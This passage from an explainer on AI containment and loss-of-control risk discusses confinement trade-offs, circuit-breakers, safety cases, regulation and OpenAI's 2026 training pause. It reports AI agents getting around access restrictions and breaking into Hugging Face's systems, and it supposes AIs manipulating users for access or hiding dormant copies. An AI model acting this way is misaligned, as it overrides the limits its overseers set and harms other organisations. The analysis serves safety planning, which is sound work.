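Some omissions are easier to fix than others. Babcock and colleagues listed communication between simultaneous tests in 2016, so the July message board was foreseeable. A developer could have found the requirement in their paper and checked for it. Longer lists now exist, including MIT's AI Risk Repository, which Jackson and colleagues cite as evidence that the risks are many and varied. Checking a case against such lists would catch many oversights, though even a long list can be incomplete.

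A developer can also rely less on imagining what an AI might try by arguing from a property of the container. If no information can pass between two tests, every plan that requires coordination across them fails, including plans nobody has thought of. A one-time pad similarly defeats every method of reading the message without the key. Five of the six requirements that Babcock and colleagues set are properties of this sort. The exception is tripwires, because somebody has to decide in advance what should trigger them.

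The developer then has to show that the container has the property. In Anthropic's tests, an argument that began with "the model has no internet connection" would have been logically valid, but its conclusion would have been wrong because that premise was false. Still, checking whether a connection exists is much easier than listing everything a capable model might do with one.

People who didn't build the container are more likely to notice such mistakes. Babcock and colleagues cite a saying among security specialists that anyone can invent a system they can't break themselves. Somani and colleagues therefore recommend validated safety cases, and want outside researchers and government institutes to help build them. In 2026, outside reviewers found gaps in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

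OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to strengthen public institutions so they can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. An evaluation shortly before release would protect the public from a dangerous product, but it would come too late for an escape during training or testing, when most known escapes happened. Reviewers would therefore need access to the sandbox while the developer is still using it.

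They would also need time. Babcock and colleagues expected confidence in a container to come from years of development and careful review by many independent experts. Under OpenAI's proposal, the documents for a training run have to be ready before the run can continue, and the company may have changed both the model and the sandbox since the last review.

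## How do scenarios decide which safety work comes first?

Safety cases, escape tests and outside reviews take time and money, so developers and governments have to choose which failures to prepare for first. A scenario helps them choose if they can use it to work out what a precaution would change. Sometimes a precaution reduces one danger but increases another, and an early example concerns confinement itself.

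### How strict should confinement be?

Baum and colleagues used their 2017 fault tree to consider how strictly people should confine an AI that might become superintelligent. Strict confinement, such as disconnecting the AI from the internet and putting it in a Faraday cage to block radio signals, makes containment less likely to fail. But it also limits how much the AI can observe people's decisions and get guidance from trainers, which are two ways it might learn human values. Strict confinement could therefore raise another probability in the tree, the chance that people fail to give the AI safe goals.

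The total risk is a product, so confinement helps if it lowers the chance that containment fails by a larger factor than it raises the chance of unsafe goals. Baum and colleagues put these chances at 0.51 and 0.55. Suppose, for illustration, that stricter confinement lowers the chance of containment failure to 0.40. The total risk then falls only if the chance of unsafe goals stays below about 0.70. If that chance rises to 0.65, the chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 24%, but if it rises to 0.75, the chance of catastrophe rises to 27%.

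Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about confinement. Bostrom proposed a single international project whose scientists would live in physical isolation, with one carefully vetted channel to the rest of the world. Goertzel argued that an open project would be safer, because an AI that engages with many human minds while it modifies itself is less likely to develop in an unwanted direction.

The figures that Baum and colleagues attributed to them help to explain why. On Bostrom's figures, people fail to give the AI safe goals 90% of the time anyway, so confinement can't raise that rate much. Even if confinement made that failure certain, it would be worthwhile as long as it cut the chance of a containment failure by more than 10%. On Goertzel's figures, people fail only 40% of the time, so confinement could raise the rate much more. If it made that failure certain, it would have to cut the chance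 of a containment failure by more than 60% to be worthwhile.

How strictly an AI should be confined also depends on how well people can judge its values. If they can recognise bad values early, they can shut the AI down while it is weak, and strict confinement adds less protection. Baum and colleagues point out that recognising bad values depends partly on how hard people look, since even an AI that is bad at deception can succeed if nobody is checking.

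They had no estimate of how the two probabilities change as confinement gets stricter, so they didn't calculate an ideal strictness. They did suggest easing the trade-off by putting a large record of human decisions and ethical reflection inside the confinement with the AI. Developers now do something similar when they pre-train language models on an enormous amount of human writing. This weakens the argument that a model needs contact with the outside world to learn what people value, although learning this doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it.

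### Finding the step to guard

When several conditions in a fault tree must all hold for a failure to occur, halving the probability of any one of them halves the probability of the failure. Likewise, halving any of the four factors in the formula for cyberattack damage halves the damage. The fault tree alone therefore doesn't identify the best place for a safeguard, and the analyst also has to ask which factor people can reduce most for the money.

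When a disaster can happen by any of several routes, however, a team could do excellent work on the least likely one and barely change the total risk. Suppose three independent routes have probabilities of 10%, 3% and 1%, which gives a total of about 13.6%. Halving the largest probability lowers the total to 8.8%, while eliminating the smallest lowers it only to 12.7%.

The most valuable safeguard is often one that affects a step shared by several routes. In the same example, a precaution that halved the probability of all three routes would lower the total to 6.9%. A limit on outgoing data could stop a thief, a careless employee or a misaligned model from sending a copy of the weights out over the company's network. An analyst can find shared steps by looking for events that appear in many minimal cut sets.

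The most useful safeguard against misuse depends on the attacker. OpenAI works with other developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, on shared threat models of how people could turn AI abilities into weapons and where different attackers face bottlenecks. If a novice's main difficulty is technical knowledge, a model that withholds that knowledge removes a lot of risk. If the main difficulty is getting materials, controls on suppliers probably matter more, and further filtering of the model's answers may achieve little.

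These calculations tend to overstate what a safeguard will achieve, because attackers adapt. A criminal group that can no longer use one route may switch to another the analyst considered unlikely. A safeguard that covers several routes leaves fewer alternatives, which is another reason to prefer it.

### Three sets of priorities

Apollo Research, Gruetzemacher and RAND all wrote about loss of control, but they recommend starting in different places.

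Stix and colleagues, of Apollo, concentrate on what people can decide about a system: its deployment context (where people use it and for what), its affordances (the resources and connections through which it can act) and its permissions. They set aside what a model can do and what it tends to do, because researchers don't yet understand well enough how these contribute to loss of control. They first ask whether the deployment context is high-stakes, as in critical infrastructure, the military, or AI research and development, and then whether a failure there could spread to other systems. They also warn that a future AI might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more access, so limits that are adequate at first may not last.

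They start here because they expect economic and strategic pressure to put AI into more and more important positions until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and ability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Because nobody can rule out malfunctions in advance, they think society will almost certainly face a loss-of-control threat at some point, and that preparation means indefinitely keeping the vulnerability from turning into a disaster. They don't estimate the probability of any particular scenario.

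This approach suits scenarios in which somebody can refuse, as in RAND's story about the security AI. It is much less useful once thieves have a copy of the model, because they decide what to connect it to. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an intermediate case, because OpenAI had restricted the agents' access but they got around the restrictions. Apollo's list of high-stakes contexts includes AI research, so a company that followed it would at least have examined the agents' test environment closely.

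Gruetzemacher starts later, when people have already lost control and need to regain it. For accidental failures, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast or the systems that rapidly shut down a nuclear reactor. The circuit-breakers separate systems that are reacting to each other too quickly, so that people can investigate and then restart them. If a circuit-breaker fails, the systems should disconnect by default.

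For adversarial failures, Gruetzemacher proposes a graduated series of steps, adapted from the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy. The steps follow the three severity classes, with power cuts as the last resort. Each successive step needs authorisation from more senior officials, and nobody reverses a step until they have verified that the threat is gone. An AI might, for example, leave dormant copies of itself on ordinary people's devices and start again when the network comes back, so a circuit-breaker designed for a quick restart would be unsuitable.

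The third recommendation is to invest in two kinds of resilience. One keeps recovery possible whatever the AI does. Robots could need regular cryptographic approval from equipment that people control, and power stations could have physical shutdown switches that nobody can override remotely. The other helps people survive a drastic response, through reserves of food and medicine and backup power. Leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know people can live through it.

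Gruetzemacher also hopes that resilience will deter an AI from attempting a takeover by making the outcome harder to predict. This assumes the AI weighs its chances of success. In July, several of OpenAI's agents volunteered to end their own runs, so the threat of shutdown might not have deterred them. Gruetzemacher acknowledges the related problem that an AI may take large risks if it expects its developers to replace it soon.

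The plan is only for catastrophes and leaves out detection and verification. It also assumes that the AI depends on infrastructure that authorities can find and control, which Gruetzemacher says they would need to check in an adversarial case. Most importantly, responders have to know whether they face an accident or an adversary. The July attack doesn't clearly fit either category, because the agents deliberately broke into another company's systems but weren't mainly trying to escape human control. Circuit-breakers at a single facility are probably the best place to start, since they would help in both cases and Gruetzemacher thinks developers can build them now with little political difficulty.

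RAND's preparedness report covers the earlier stage that Gruetzemacher leaves out. Somani and colleagues found that developers and governments lack a common way to recognise loss of control. Detection relies mostly on developers' own monitoring and pre-release tests, with limited outside checking, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Companies' safety policies differ on how to escalate a warning. Ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, are essential but may not be enough, and containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

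They therefore recommend standard tests, protected channels for whistleblowers, and regular exercises in which developers practise escalating an alarm. They also want governments to consider making incident reports mandatory. These priorities make most sense for scenarios that give some warning and develop slowly enough for people to act on it. In the July attack, for example, OpenAI's staff saw signs for weeks but didn't connect them. Better reporting between agencies would help much less if an AI concealed itself well and then acted within minutes.

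### What the law requires

The law also influences which work comes first, because a company must do what the law requires even if its own analysis suggests starting elsewhere. Measure 3.3 of the EU Code of Practice covers systemic risk modelling. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies should use the results to design their tests, and should update their risk analysis with what they learn from monitoring a released model.

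The Code also requires independent outside evaluators unless a company shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or it can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal for containment, since few outsiders have studied how frontier models behave in training.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act is similar. OpenAI combines the American and European duties in its governance framework by using the term "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks.

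These rules require companies to think about severe scenarios, but they leave most of the difficult judgements open. They don't set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe or a minimum number of scenarios to consider. A company can comply by choosing a limit and explaining it, even if a rival chooses a very different one.

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is also vague about methods. Under it, companies accept that they will often need methods that are "at least the state of the art" unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. Researchers in AI risk modelling haven't agreed on which kind of diagram suits which risk, so a company has considerable freedom to decide what the state of the art is. The standard would be reasonable in a field with established methods.

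SB 53 requires developers to identify and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, but it doesn't define "loss of control". Even the July attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, so companies have a clearer legal reason to spend money on preparing for a disaster than on investigating a smaller failure.

### A threshold that changed a training plan

In August 2026, OpenAI changed its training plans partly because of a threshold it had written in advance. Its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, has two main levels of dangerous ability. The framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches "High", and also during development for one that reaches "Critical", "irrespective of deployment plans". The second rule is the one that matters for containment because it applies while the model is still in the company's own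 sandbox.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On August 6, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, was Critical. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

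OpenAI gave a fuller account on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened and attacked its research environments. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack on Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra.

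When work resumed, OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new, more secure environments first, which shows its priorities fairly clearly. It also accepted that monitoring would continue to take computing power, which it estimated at about 20% of the amount needed to run the monitored models.

It is hard to know how much the threshold contributed to delaying the largest run. Immediately after the July attack, and before the finding about Astra, OpenAI had already stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The finding led to further restrictions, including monitoring every use of Astra with tools, even outside training and tests. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the attack or the finding alone would have been enough to cause the delay. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical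 threshold and called it the first that the company had placed at that level.

So neither of the two models in the July attack had officially reached Critical. OpenAI had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The threshold measures only a model's capabilities, which were just one cause of the attack. A company that waited for a model to reach Critical before securing its training environment would have acted too late.

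The threshold had a clear advantage because it committed OpenAI to a response before the company knew which model would trigger it or how inconvenient the delay would be. OpenAI also imposed restrictions when it couldn't rule the ability out, without waiting for proof. But the scenarios behind the threshold were getting old. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, and that OpenAI was rewriting it.

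Companies can also draw different conclusions from similar dangers. Four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said that the safeguards in its own report made a pause unnecessary. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that pacing should mean giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length. Someone would still have to decide what those standards are and whether a company has met them. Axios noted that market pressure could affect how long companies wait.

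On September 28, OpenAI postponed a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised security concerns, and this delay had more to do with the model's behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company needed to balance this against unauthorised actions. Persistence is useful to customers, but it was also part of the problem in July.

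### Rare catastrophes and likelier harms

Some critics think dramatic scenarios lead people to the wrong priorities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how quickly AI affects society, and they think people who overlook this rely too much on slowing AI down to keep society safe. They prefer a broad set of defences, with model alignment as only one part. They consider society's resilience the most neglected part and think it should become central.

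Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, even an excellent sandbox protects the public only from the models of the company that uses it, while better defences at hospitals and power stations help no matter who made the model. They acknowledge, though, that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who is suing several AI companies over copyright, calls science-fiction scenarios "primarily a vessel for fear" and says they don't lead to realistic policy (*Big AI to humanity*, 2026). Butterick's example is a newspaper article about rogue AIs that break out of their container and design a supervirus. But Butterick considers the first half of that story plausible and says it is already happening. A story can therefore start with a real weakness even if its ending is implausible.

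The main argument for preparing for rare catastrophes is that nobody can learn from a mistake that ends in extinction or permanent loss of control. With most other harms, people can correct a bad policy after seeing the results. The possible scale matters too. If an event had a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people, a safeguard that reduced that chance by a tenth would save 800,000 lives on average. Baum and colleagues similarly argue that even a 10% chance of a major catastrophe, their lowest total, could justify extensive government regulation.

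The answer depends on a probability nobody can measure, which weakens this argument. If the chance were 0.001%, the same safeguard would save 8,000 lives on average, and many ordinary health programmes might be a better use of the money. A writer can also make almost any precaution look worthwhile by imagining a terrible enough outcome. An unlikely scenario can still be worth considering, but its writer should at least explain how the outcome could happen and why the proposed safeguard would prevent it.

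How much the two sides compete depends on who is doing the work. An engineer who secures OpenAI's training environment would probably not otherwise be stockpiling food or protecting a hospital's network. But legislators and journalists have limited time, and a month they spend on superintelligence may well be taken from work on fraud or unsafe medical advice. The objection is therefore stronger against dramatic scenarios in public debate than against containment work inside AI companies.

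The two sides also agree on more than their language suggests. Gruetzemacher starts from some of the most extreme scenarios in the literature but recommends food reserves, medical supplies and backup power, which would all help in an ordinary cyberattack or natural disaster. Kapoor and colleagues could support much of that list without believing in a rogue AI. Apollo's limits on access protect against both a simple software fault and a hostile superintelligence.

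General resilience can't replace every precaution. It helps people recover, so it does little against outcomes they can't recover from, and it works slowly compared with a limit on what one agent can reach. Some other preparations are useful only in a rare scenario and could do great harm if someone used them by mistake. The clearest example is an automatic system that cuts off a country's electricity to stop an AI. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable at the national level because a false alarm would be so destructive. A government should want much stronger evidence before building such a system than before buying backup generators.
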